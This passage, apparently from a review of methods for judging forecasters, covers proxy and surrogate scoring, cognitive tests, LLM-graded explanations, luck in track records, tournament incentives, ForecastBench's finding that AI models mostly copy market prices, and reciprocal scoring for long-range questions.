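Proxy scores also put people who are better than the crowd at a disadvantage. The best possible score is zero, which a forecaster gets by matching the crowd exactly, so someone who knew the true chance of every event would score worse whenever the crowd was wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a related case, in which 19 of 20 equally skilled forecasters give the same answer and the twentieth gives a very different one. A proxy score would rank the twentieth forecaster last, even though that person may have information the others lack, which would make their forecast the most useful addition to the group.

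### Results from forecasting tournaments

The best evidence on how well proxy scores work comes from the Good Judgment Project. Atanasov and Himmelstein analyzed 515 of its forecasters, all of whom worked alone and had made more than one forecast on each of at least ten questions. They split each person's questions randomly into two halves and tested whether a signal from one half predicted accuracy on the other. They also included tests and questionnaires that the forecasters had completed. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation, so a higher number means a more informative signal.

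| Signal | When it is available | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | After questions resolve | 0.74 |
| Proxy score, all forecasts | While questions are open | 0.60 |
| Proxy score, first forecasts only | Once several people have answered | 0.52 |
| Size of revisions (smaller is better) | After people revise | 0.45 |
| Frequency of revisions (more is better) | After people revise | 0.32 |
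| Reasoning tests | Before any forecast | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge tests | Before any forecast | 0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | With the forecasts | 0.00 |

Proxy scores predicted accuracy better than any other signal available to an organizer before any results. They accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in accuracy, compared with about 55 percent for past accuracy, which can be measured only once some results are in.

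Part of the 0.60 may reflect diligence in updating forecasts. As an event approaches, a well-informed crowd moves toward the right answer, and someone who leaves an old forecast in place ends up further from both the crowd and the outcome than someone who updates. This explanation applies less to the 0.52 for first forecasts, which is also more relevant to an organizer who has to choose people early.

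The setting was also favorable. The project's crowd was good at its questions, most of which resolved within a few months. The leaderboard ranked people by their Brier scores, so they had no reason to imitate one another. But forecasters who know they will be ranked by their closeness to the crowd may start to guess what the crowd will say.

Atanasov and Himmelstein also used a statistical model to select the most useful combination of signals. When no results were available, the model gave the most weight to proxy scores from first forecasts. The next most useful signal was boldness, meaning how far a person's first forecasts were from 50 percent. Among people equally close to the crowd, bolder forecasters tended to be more accurate. This may be a side effect of how the researchers built the average. If they had pushed it further from 50 percent, boldness might have added little or nothing.

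Another version of the model also used people's accuracy on half of their questions to predict their accuracy on the rest. Proxy scores on the remaining questions still received the largest weight. An organizer who already has some results can therefore benefit from using proxy scores as well.

Himmelstein and colleagues found a weaker relationship in a study they later published as *The Wisdom of Many in Few*. They asked 175 people to forecast 11 events, such as the 2020 presidential election and the price of Bitcoin, five times at three-week intervals. Proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with accuracy on the same events. The researchers then split the events into a group of five and a group of six, in all 462 possible ways, and used the scores from one group to predict accuracy on the other. The average correlation was 0.44. A lower figure is to be expected, because five or six events measure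 skill poorly, while the halves in the Good Judgment Project data averaged more than 20 questions. Even past accuracy predicted only slightly better than proxy scores did in this study.

The scores also separated poor forecasters from the rest more clearly than they separated strong ones from one another, as the midpoint rule would suggest. Himmelstein and colleagues point out that 11 events may be too few to distinguish among strong forecasters.

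The researchers also tested what an organizer could gain by following the people with the best scores. In each round, they ranked everyone on the earlier rounds and checked how the top-ranked people did next. The single top-ranked forecaster was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. The same person ranked first in every round, so the researchers also drew people at random from the top 50 to check that the result didn't depend on one exceptional individual. These people also did better than people drawn from the whole sample, mainly because they made fewer large errors. But a group of top scorers was no more accurate than a larger random group, so the scores let an organizer match a crowd's accuracy with a few people but not exceed it.

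Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues measured success by comparing forecasters two at a time. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein's review, the person with the better proxy score after 30 questions was also more accurate on other questions in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is useful for choosing 50 people out of 500, but it is a poor basis for telling one particular person that they are worse than another.

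### Similarity scores

In 2019 Kurvers and colleagues proposed a simple measure that counts how often a person's yes-or-no answers match those of their peers. It discards a lot of information when applied to probabilities, because forecasts of 3 and 45 percent both become a no.

Suppose that a person is right a fraction a of the time, that each peer is right a fraction r of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They will give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

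ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) = (1 − r) + a(2r − 1)

If the peers are right 70 percent of the time, someone who is right 90 percent of the time will match them on 66 percent of questions, and someone who is right 60 percent of the time will match them on 54 percent. If the peers are right only 40 percent of the time, the figures are 42 and 48 percent, so the less accurate person agrees with them more often.

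In the four datasets that Atanasov and Himmelstein list from this work, the rank correlation between similarity and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.84. Both measures were calculated on the same questions, so these correlations are not comparable with the 0.60 for proxy scores, which were used to predict accuracy on different questions.

### Correcting for the crowd's habits

Proxy and similarity scores do not correct for the crowd's errors. Liu and Chen (2018) tried to do so in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*. Their method uses one randomly chosen peer's yes or no in place of the outcome, then adjusts the score for how often such peers are wrong.

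Let m be the rate at which peers say no when the truth is yes, and f the rate at which they say yes when the truth is no. Let S(yes) be the Brier score that the forecaster would get if the event happened, and S(no) the score if it didn't. If the peer says yes, the forecaster's surrogate score is

[(1 − f) × S(yes) − m × S(no)] ÷ (1 − f − m)

If the peer says no, it is

[(1 − m) × S(no) − f × S(yes)] ÷ (1 − f − m)

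If a forecaster says 80 percent, S(yes) is 0.04 and S(no) is 0.64. If peers miss 30 percent of true yeses and wrongly say yes to 10 percent of true noes, the surrogate score is −0.26 when the peer says yes and 0.74 when the peer says no. Neither is a Brier score this forecast could receive, but their averages are correct. If the event is going to happen, the peer says yes 70 percent of the time, and the average is 0.04. If it isn't, the peer says yes 10 percent of the time, and the average is 0.64. The surrogate score is noisier than the true score, and the noise grows as the peers get closer to guessing and the formula's denominator shrinks toward zero.

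The organizer does not know m and f in advance, so Liu and Chen estimate them from patterns of agreement among the peers. Suppose the true answer is yes on 40 percent of the questions and the peers have the error rates above. Each peer will then say yes 34 percent of the time, and two peers will both say yes on about 20 percent of questions, compared with about 12 percent if their answers were unrelated. The organizer also counts how often three peers all say yes. These three rates are enough to work out both error rates and the share of questions whose true answer is yes, as long as the organizer knows whether yes or no is more often the true answer. Otherwise, the same rates could come from a crowd that is mostly right or one that is mostly wrong.

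The estimate depends on peers making mistakes independently, because it attributes all of their extra agreement to the truth. If many peers believe the same false rumor, their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are. The method also assumes that each peer's error rates are the same on every question. It can therefore correct a general habit, such as saying yes too readily, but it cannot detect when the crowd is badly wrong about one event.

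Liu and Chen tested the method on several sets of questions with known answers. In one, 20 people judged whether works of art cost more than a given price. For one of the two price classes, their answers were wrong 61 percent of the time, and the method estimated 57 percent without using the correct prices. It did worse on a set of skin lesions, estimating error rates of 13 and 29 percent when the true rates were 29 and 43 percent. Shared mistakes would produce such underestimates. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that, across 14 datasets in a later study, surrogate scores tracked accuracy slightly better than the simpler proxy scores.

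### Choosing a smaller crowd

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested whether peer prediction, which scores people's reports against other people's reports when there is no answer key, could improve the final forecast. They used five peer prediction methods, including proxy and surrogate scoring. For each event, they averaged the forecasts of the top-scoring 10 percent of people, or of the top ten people if that was more.

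Four established ways of combining forecasts, including a plain average of everyone's forecasts, each did well on some of the 14 datasets and poorly on others. The selected groups were more consistent and significantly more accurate overall, and the choice among the five selection methods made no significant difference.

People chosen for agreeing with a crowd can beat it because the scores cover many questions, and someone who is usually close to the crowd is probably well informed. On a question where careless forecasters have pulled the average toward 50 percent, the well-informed people may all be further from 50 percent than the average is. Selection can remove this kind of error, which comes from the weaker forecasters, but not a mistake that the selected people share.

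This result is more encouraging than that of Himmelstein and colleagues, who found no gain over a larger crowd. Their 11 events gave them little information for ranking people, and their crowd had few careless members to remove. An organizer might also compare people with a better crowd. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest measuring how far people's forecasts are from the average of proven forecasters, and reciprocal scoring goes further by rewarding people for predicting such a group's forecasts.

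### Reasoning tests

All of these scores need a crowd that has answered the same questions, but reasoning tests don't, and an organizer can give them before anyone makes a forecast. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found that intelligence, one of the traits they measured in advance, consistently predicted accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.27 in the Good Judgment Project data.

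*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger relationship between test scores and forecasting accuracy. In the first study, 170 people took about 103 minutes of tests, including number series, pattern puzzles and questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Their average test scores had a correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy on 15 forecasting questions. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was about 0.67. A 17-minute selection of the tests had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy in the first group.

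The gap between 0.27 and 0.67 probably comes more from the people and the questions than from the tests. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were volunteers who had stuck with a demanding hobby, and with few weak members, the group left the tests less to detect. Merkle and colleagues asked only about quantities that change over time and had people state a range of possible values for each, which is itself close to a numeracy test. An organizer could expect a lot from 17 minutes of testing when screening the general public, but should expect less when choosing among professional analysts.

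The tests were also more informative about low scorers than about high scorers. Merkle and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that picks each person's next test based on their results so far. But most people would have taken the tests in much the same order, so a fixed sequence would work nearly as well.

### Written explanations

Many forecasters also explain their reasoning, and an organizer can evaluate an explanation as soon as it arrives. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project. For about $400, they had a large language model, GPT-4o, score each one from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, such as the use of statistics, reliance on gut feeling, and whether the stated probability fits the argument. They then used a statistical procedure to combine these scores into a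 single measure of quality.

This score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. The first figure is low partly because even an excellent forecast can have an unlucky result. The strongest signs of a poor forecaster were oversimplifying and giving a probability that did not fit the argument. The method still needs outcomes at some stage, because the researchers used past results to decide how much each pattern should count. But the same weights also worked in a separate forecasting study, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.46, so a new organizer could reuse them.

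Karvetski and colleagues also compared the explanation score with past accuracy as a predictor of how well a forecaster would do the next season. Past accuracy had an average correlation of 0.70 with next-season accuracy, and the explanation score reached 0.55. Both figures may be too high, because the measure of accuracy also rewarded people for answering more questions. For individual forecasts, the explanation score did slightly better than the forecaster's past accuracy, at 0.16 against 0.13. The explanation score can detect a careless forecast by someone who is usually careful.

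Like proxy scores and reasoning tests, explanation scores were more useful for identifying weak forecasters than for identifying the best. Average accuracy rose steeply within the bottom third of scores and much more slowly above it.

The same study includes a direct test of peer approval. In the project's final season, forecasters on a parallel platform read some of the explanations as tips and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5, without seeing the accompanying probabilities. The raters had already forecast the same questions and had a checklist for good reasoning. Their average ratings correlated at 0.40 with forecasters' accuracy, compared with 0.50 for the language model's scores on the same explanations. The peer correlation is well above the figure of about 0.18 in Burgman's workshops, where experts rated colleagues after hearing about their careers, which fits the idea that peers judge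 better when they can see some of the work. For single forecasts, however, the ratings correlated with accuracy at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the model's scores. One reason may be that the raters liked long explanations. Length correlated at 0.62 with their ratings but hardly at all with the accuracy of single forecasts.

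## How many results does it take to find a good judge, and when do results mislead?

Proxy scores, reasoning tests and graded explanations are substitutes for results, and researchers evaluate them by how well they predict results. But a short run of results is mostly luck, and even a long run can favor the wrong person, depending on which results the organizer counts and what the winner receives.

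### How luck fades

Suppose each event in a series independently has a 70 percent chance of happening. Clara says 70 percent every time and Dev says 60. When an event happens, Clara's Brier score is 0.09 and Dev's is 0.16, so she beats him by 0.07. When it doesn't, she scores 0.49 to his 0.36 and loses by 0.13. Her average advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13, or 0.01 per question. Its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies from question to question, is about 0.09, nine times the average.

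Clara's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. After 20 questions, her expected lead is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.41, so she has about a 69 percent chance of being ahead. Her chance rises to about 86 percent after 100 questions and 95 percent after about 230. These chances use the normal approximation and count a tie as half a lead.

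If an event's true chance is q and a rival's forecast is always off by d, a forecaster who gives the exact chance beats the rival by an average of d² per question, with a standard deviation of 2d√(q(1 − q)). Halving d therefore quadruples the number of questions needed to tell the two apart. The table shows the chance that a forecaster who correctly says 70 percent is ahead of each of three rivals.

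| Questions | Rival says 65% | Rival says 60% | Rival says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 50 | 65% | 78% | 94% |
| 100 | 71% | 86% | 99% |
| 500 | 89% | 99% | over 99% |

Twenty results can expose a poor forecaster, but even 500 leave some doubt about which of two good ones is better.

The table also assumes that events are unrelated, which is rarely true of state results in the same election, as 2016 showed. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, reported in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) that the superforecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. These figures assumed that the Democrat would win Alaska, which was still too close to call. About three quarters of the gap came from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the Democrats won and the superforecasters had given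 them better odds than the market had. If the Democrat had lost Iowa, where the superforecasters had given him a 52 percent chance and the market 43 percent, the gap would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. A national swing against the Democrats would have hurt the superforecasters' scores in all three states.

### How stable track records are

Scoring the same people twice also shows how much of a track record is luck. For the Good Judgment Project, Atanasov and Himmelstein's random halves gave a correlation of 0.74, but forecasters' leaderboard ranks correlated at only 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. At a correlation of about 0.4, someone who finishes well above average should expect to keep only about 40 percent of that advantage the next season.

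Each season had 100 or more questions, so a shortage of questions does not explain the drop. One likely reason is that random halves of a season's questions cover the same months. Someone who follows the news closely that year, or is right about a crisis that several questions concern, benefits in both halves. The leaderboard also gave people the median score on any question they skipped, which pulled those who answered few questions toward the middle regardless of skill. Karvetski and colleagues' higher season-to-season figure of 0.70 may partly reflect how many questions people answered, which may vary less between seasons than accuracy does.

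The project also ran prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Traders' rankings by earnings were even less stable, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.18 between seasons. Earnings depend on the size and price of a trader's bets as well as on whether they are right, so a few large bets can determine a trader's rank for the season.

Track records also reflect effort. The accuracy of people's last forecast on each question was more consistent across the two halves (0.83) than that of their first (0.68). Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest this is because last forecasts reflect how diligently people update, and how often they update was almost perfectly consistent (0.98). An organizer who wants a single quick judgment should probably look at a person's record on first forecasts.

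A person's record in one subject only partly predicts their record in another. Tetlock measured political experts' calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities matched the frequency of events. The correlation between their calibration inside and outside their specialties was 0.39.

### How many results a proxy score is worth

An organizer who has proxy scores may want to know how many results it would take to do as well. Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to predict how a test's reliability changes with its length. If scores on two sets of n questions correlate at r, a record on m questions should have a reliability of

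m ÷ (m + n(1 − r)/r)

A track record of m questions should correlate with accuracy on another n questions at the square root of the product of its reliability and r. With r at 0.74, the track record needs a reliability of 0.49 to match the proxy scores' correlation of 0.60, and it reaches that reliability when m is one third of n.

Atanasov and Himmelstein's review describes dividing all the questions people answered into halves. The 515 people answered an average of 113 questions, so n is about 56 per half and the answer is about 19 results. The review also gives an average of 21.5 questions per half for the same people, which would make the answer about 7 results, but that figure counts only questions on which people revised their forecasts.

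Both answers are rough calculations from the correlations in the review, which does not give either answer itself. They assume that every question measures the same skill equally well, that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on another, and that everyone answered the average number of questions. Many people answered fewer, so the true figure is probably somewhat below 19.

The ratio is more reliable than either number because it doesn't depend on the size of the halves. In this tournament, one result was worth about three questions scored against the crowd, or about five if the proxy score used only first forecasts. On the same assumptions, with 56 questions per half, the correlation would have risen to about 0.73 with 50 results and about 0.79 with 100.

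Half of the project's questions closed within 81 days, so results could become a better guide than proxy scores within a few months. An organizer whose questions take ten years to resolve would have to rely on proxy scores for much longer, or hope that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

### Bold forecasts that come true

More results reduce the effect of luck, but they don't help an organizer who looks at the wrong ones. After a financial crash, for instance, people look for whoever predicted it.

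Suppose a crash has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. A careful economist says 5 percent every year and an alarmist says 60. Over 20 years there is one crash. In that year the alarmist has a Brier score of 0.16 and the careful economist 0.90, so the alarmist looks far better. Over all 20 years, however, the alarmist averages 0.35 and the careful economist 0.05.

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Good forecasters temper their forecasts because they know that extreme events are rare. People who overreact to weak evidence make more extreme forecasts, so they are overrepresented among those who are right when something extreme happens. Denrell and Fang found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters, where the people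 who best predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes how, if the public checks forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every time. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it stops being proper once someone uses the outcome to decide which forecasts to score.

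The basic remedy is to score every forecast, including warnings about things that never happened. An organizer who cares mostly about disasters can still give them more weight. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scoring rules that focus on part of the range of possible outcomes, such as a severe fall in economic output. Each quarter, the rule scores the probability the forecaster gave to such a fall, whether or not one followed, so false alarms count against the forecaster.

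### Prizes for first place

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty in people who want the best expected score. But when people compete for a single prize, they want the best chance of finishing first, and they can often improve that chance by being dishonest.

Suppose ten people all believe an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and the best score on this one question wins a prize. If they all say 70 percent, they tie and each gets a tenth of the prize. But if one of them says 71 percent, she wins the whole prize whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten, and her expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.0001. Even saying 69 percent would win her the prize three times in ten.

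Longer contests weaken the incentive to exaggerate forecasts but don't remove it. When many contestants have similar ability, the winner needs luck as well as skill, and exaggerated forecasts increase the role of luck. The Good Judgment Project selected superforecasters by rank, which created some incentive to exaggerate, though the number of questions would have limited it.

An organizer can avoid the problem by paying people according to their scores instead of their ranks. For contests that must have one winner, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues proposed using lotteries in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. For each event, the organizer holds a lottery for one point, and a person's chance of winning it rises with how far their proper score beats everyone else's. The person with the most points wins the contest. An honest forecast gives each person the best chance of winning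 each point, provided that the events are independent. However, the lottery adds luck, so the organizer needs more events to be confident that the best forecaster will win.

### Choosing easy questions

Forecasters who can choose their questions can also improve their scores by choosing easy ones. Someone who says 85 percent for events with a true chance of 95 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.06. Someone who says 60 percent for events with a true chance of 60 percent is the better forecaster but has an expected score of 0.24, which is four times as bad.

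The Good Judgment Project's leaderboard dealt with this by giving people the median score of their peers on questions they skipped. It did the same for the days before someone's first forecast on a question, so nobody could gain by waiting until the answer was nearly clear. A weak forecaster could still benefit from skipping hard questions, because the median score would be better than their own.

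In their own analysis, Atanasov and Himmelstein used standardized scores, which compare each person's score on a question with the average of everyone who answered it. On this measure, people who answered more questions tended to be less accurate (a correlation of 0.25 with error). They may have spread their effort too thinly, or those who answered fewer may have chosen questions they knew something about. Knowing what to skip can be a sign of skill. In one study in the review, people who more often skipped questions with no correct answer were also better forecasters, with a correlation of 0.46.

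Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates forecasters' skill while accounting for how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong forecasters from weak ones. In the Good Judgment Project data, these skill estimates correlated at only 0.30 with standardized scores on the same questions. Two reasonable ways of correcting for question difficulty can therefore produce very different rankings. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend the simpler standardized scores when most people answer only a small share of the questions.

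Comparisons become harder still when forecasters answer different questions. This happens on ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters that adds 500 questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* how it adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On the version of the leaderboard open to outside systems, the difficulty of these questions is the Brier score of the market price. The rest come from databases of stock prices, conflict deaths and the like. For these, a statistical model uses the questions that forecasters have in common to estimate every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty together.

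The adjustment appears to work well in simulations. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The outcome of a forecasting question usually becomes known regardless of the forecast, but many other judgments determine whether anyone will see an outcome. For example, when courtroom judges decide which defendants to release before trial, the court learns whether the released defendants return for their hearings, but never whether the jailed defendants would have.

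It is hard to compare judges by their results when they release different shares of defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 50 of 100 defendants and 5 of them miss a hearing, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 and 12 miss one. The strict judge's failure rate is 10 percent and the lenient judge's is 15 percent. But the lenient judge also released riskier people, and might have had a lower failure rate than the strict judge if she too had released only 50.

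A researcher could fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. That assumption fails if judges notice something in the courtroom that the files don't contain. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) reduces this problem when comparing New York City judges with an algorithm. Courts there assign cases roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers could start with the people whom lenient judges released, whose outcomes were all known, and have the algorithm choose the riskiest of them to detain until the release rate matched a stricter judge's.

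In the example, the algorithm would detain 30 of the lenient judge's 80 releases. If 3 of the remaining 50 had missed a hearing, the algorithm would have beaten the strict judge, who had 5 missed hearings at the same release rate. In the researchers' simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. Crime in their data mainly meant failing to appear in court.

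When mistakes do little harm, an organizer can approve a random sample of rejected cases and see what happens. A lender could make a few small loans to applicants it would normally refuse. The method is much less acceptable when a wrong approval could seriously hurt somebody.

### Skill borrowed from a market

A forecaster can also have a long and fairly scored record that mostly reflects other people's judgment. Someone who copies a prediction market's price will get the market's Brier score, and readers can't tell from the record alone that the forecaster only copied. The copied forecasts are useful only to people who can't see the market, and the copier may have no skill on questions that no market covers.

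Some AI models stayed close to the market's price on ForecastBench, where the version of the test that tracks the most accurate systems shows models that price. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. On market questions, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

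The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment because they often concern unusual events.

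A real difference can go undetected, especially with so few human forecasts. The institute acknowledged this and noted that the uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from old questions to new ones, which it said becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the benchmark compared steadily improving machines with a "frozen human baseline". The superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment's earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, pointed out that the humans and the current AI systems had answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but these are real limits on the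 comparison, and the institute had disclosed them itself.

The company also asked whether the leading systems were making their own forecasts or repackaging market prices. It cited a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment said superforecasters had consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In its main example, superforecasters were at 100 percent before the September 2025 rate cut and the market was in the low 90s. A market price of 93 percent would have had a Brier score of 0.005, so the example shows only a tiny advantage for the superforecasters.

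### Scoring against the price

A direct way to test whether a forecaster is copying the market price is to subtract the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question. A perfect copier gets zero, and a forecaster who improves on the price gets below zero on average, because lower Brier scores are better. ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment already does this for market questions, but its leaderboard doesn't show what a copier would score.

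Dominus worked out where that line falls, using results up to August 2026. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some of the 527 would look good by luck. In a separate comparison, the benchmark's own standard models answered identical questions with and without the market price. On a scale where always saying 50 percent scores 50, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Most of their apparent skill on these questions came from the market price, and their changes to it lowered their scores slightly.

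Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the market prices, came closest to beating the market. On 57 questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, a lead of 0.017 with an uncertainty range of 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's lead was 0.022, with a range of 0.006 to 0.040. If those leads are real, neither came only from copying the market prices. The difference between the two leads is far too small to show which forecaster is better.

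Dominus argues that these two entries don't need the correction for 527 tests, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start as a human standard. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it topped the same leaderboard. A system chosen for its high score has probably had some good luck, so its lead may be smaller than it looks.

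Scoring against the price also gives a fairer comparison between people who answered different questions, although the correction isn't perfect. Dominus found that the average forecaster did better relative to the market on questions where the market was unsure, so someone who answered more of those would have an advantage. Adjusting for this raised the superforecasters' lead only slightly, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

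The adjusted scores were also steadier than the published ones. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, though their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. The benchmark's questions had become harder on average, and the formula that converts adjusted scores to the published scale uses that average.

Subtracting the market price's score from each forecaster's score cannot change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because the same amount is subtracted from each. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, a group that builds forecasting systems, confirmed this in 25 rounds of ForecastBench data. An organizer can use a relative score to see whether someone beat the market, but not to measure how much information they have that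 the market price lacks.

Suppose a market's prices typically miss the true chance by ten percentage points, which adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score. One forecaster copies the prices. Another makes her own forecasts, which also typically miss by ten points, but her errors are unrelated to the market's. Both forecasters have the same expected Brier score as the market, so their expected score relative to it is zero. But averaging the independent forecaster's forecasts with the market's prices would reduce the added 0.01 to 0.005, while averaging the copier's forecasts with them would change nothing.

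Vaticinus Research measured how much better a forecast and the market price together predict the outcome than the price does alone. On average, adding a leading AI model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 0.1 percent of its previous value, while adding a superforecaster's raised it by about 9 percent. The AI figure did not improve between 2024 and May 2026, but it covers general-purpose models with standard prompts. Specialized systems that do their own research seemed to add somewhat more. The human figure comes from only 23 superforecasters and 56 questions in a single round, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

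An organizer can also test whether a forecaster has skill without relying on market prices by asking questions that no market covers, or by scoring forecasts made before the price was available. Neither test is fully reliable for AI systems that search the internet, since they may find a market on a related question.

By November 2026, AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Live contests have since avoided the problem of the old human baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems. In July, Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large leads in these contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25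 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 percent of the time.

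## Whom should we believe about events decades away?

Forecasting contests can rank people because their questions usually resolve within months. Some important questions take far longer, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Others never resolve, such as how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 if the government had imposed a national mask mandate. An organizer who wants careful answers to such questions has no results to score them against and must base rewards on something else.

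### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts. The organizer recruits people with strong track records, splits them into two panels that cannot communicate, and gives both panels the same questions. Each person's bonus depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other panel's median. The organizer can calculate the bonuses as soon as the forecasts arrive, even for a question about the year 2100.

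People who only have to match one another could settle on any answer. In the researchers' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each answer is an equilibrium, because if all three choose it, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, and everyone expects such modeling to lead to the same number, they can win only by doing it too. The only equilibrium left is then 500 million. People who can't communicate are meant to converge on the accurate answer because they have little else to coordinate on.

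A second model lets forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If α is the weight a forecaster gives to being right and π is the weight she gives to the prize, her best forecast is

[α × (her estimate of the truth) + π × (her estimate of the others' average)] ÷ (α + π)

If she thinks the others' information is noisy but unbiased, her best guess of their average is the same as her best guess of the truth, so her best report under the formula is what she believes.

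### Two tests of the method

In June 2021 the researchers asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and new COVID-19 cases in India. They told one group that the five most accurate people would win $100 each. They told a second group that the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group's prizes went to people drawn at random.

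On the main measure of error (lower is better), the median was −0.53 for the group paid for accuracy, −0.52 for the group paid to match the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which also counted the ranges people gave around their middle estimates, the group paid for accuracy did slightly better than the group paid to match the panel, at −0.61 against −0.51.

The people paid to match the superforecasters did not predict their forecasts very well. The superforecasters' median forecast for new cases in India was about 75,000. The group trying to match them said 122,000, close to the 118,000 from the group trying to be right. The same thing happened with forecasts of earthquakes and New York's temperature. Most participants presumably knew little about the superforecasters' opinions and fell back on their best guess, as the theory requires. But the experiment cannot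 show what people do when they know their peers' opinions and disagree with them.

The second study used the method on questions with no answer key. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and then how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their pooled forecasts implied that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save more than 40,000 lives.

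Karger and colleagues see this agreement as a sign that the method gives stable results. But the teams had access to the same epidemiological models and news stories, so they could also have shared mistakes. Their pooled median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September.

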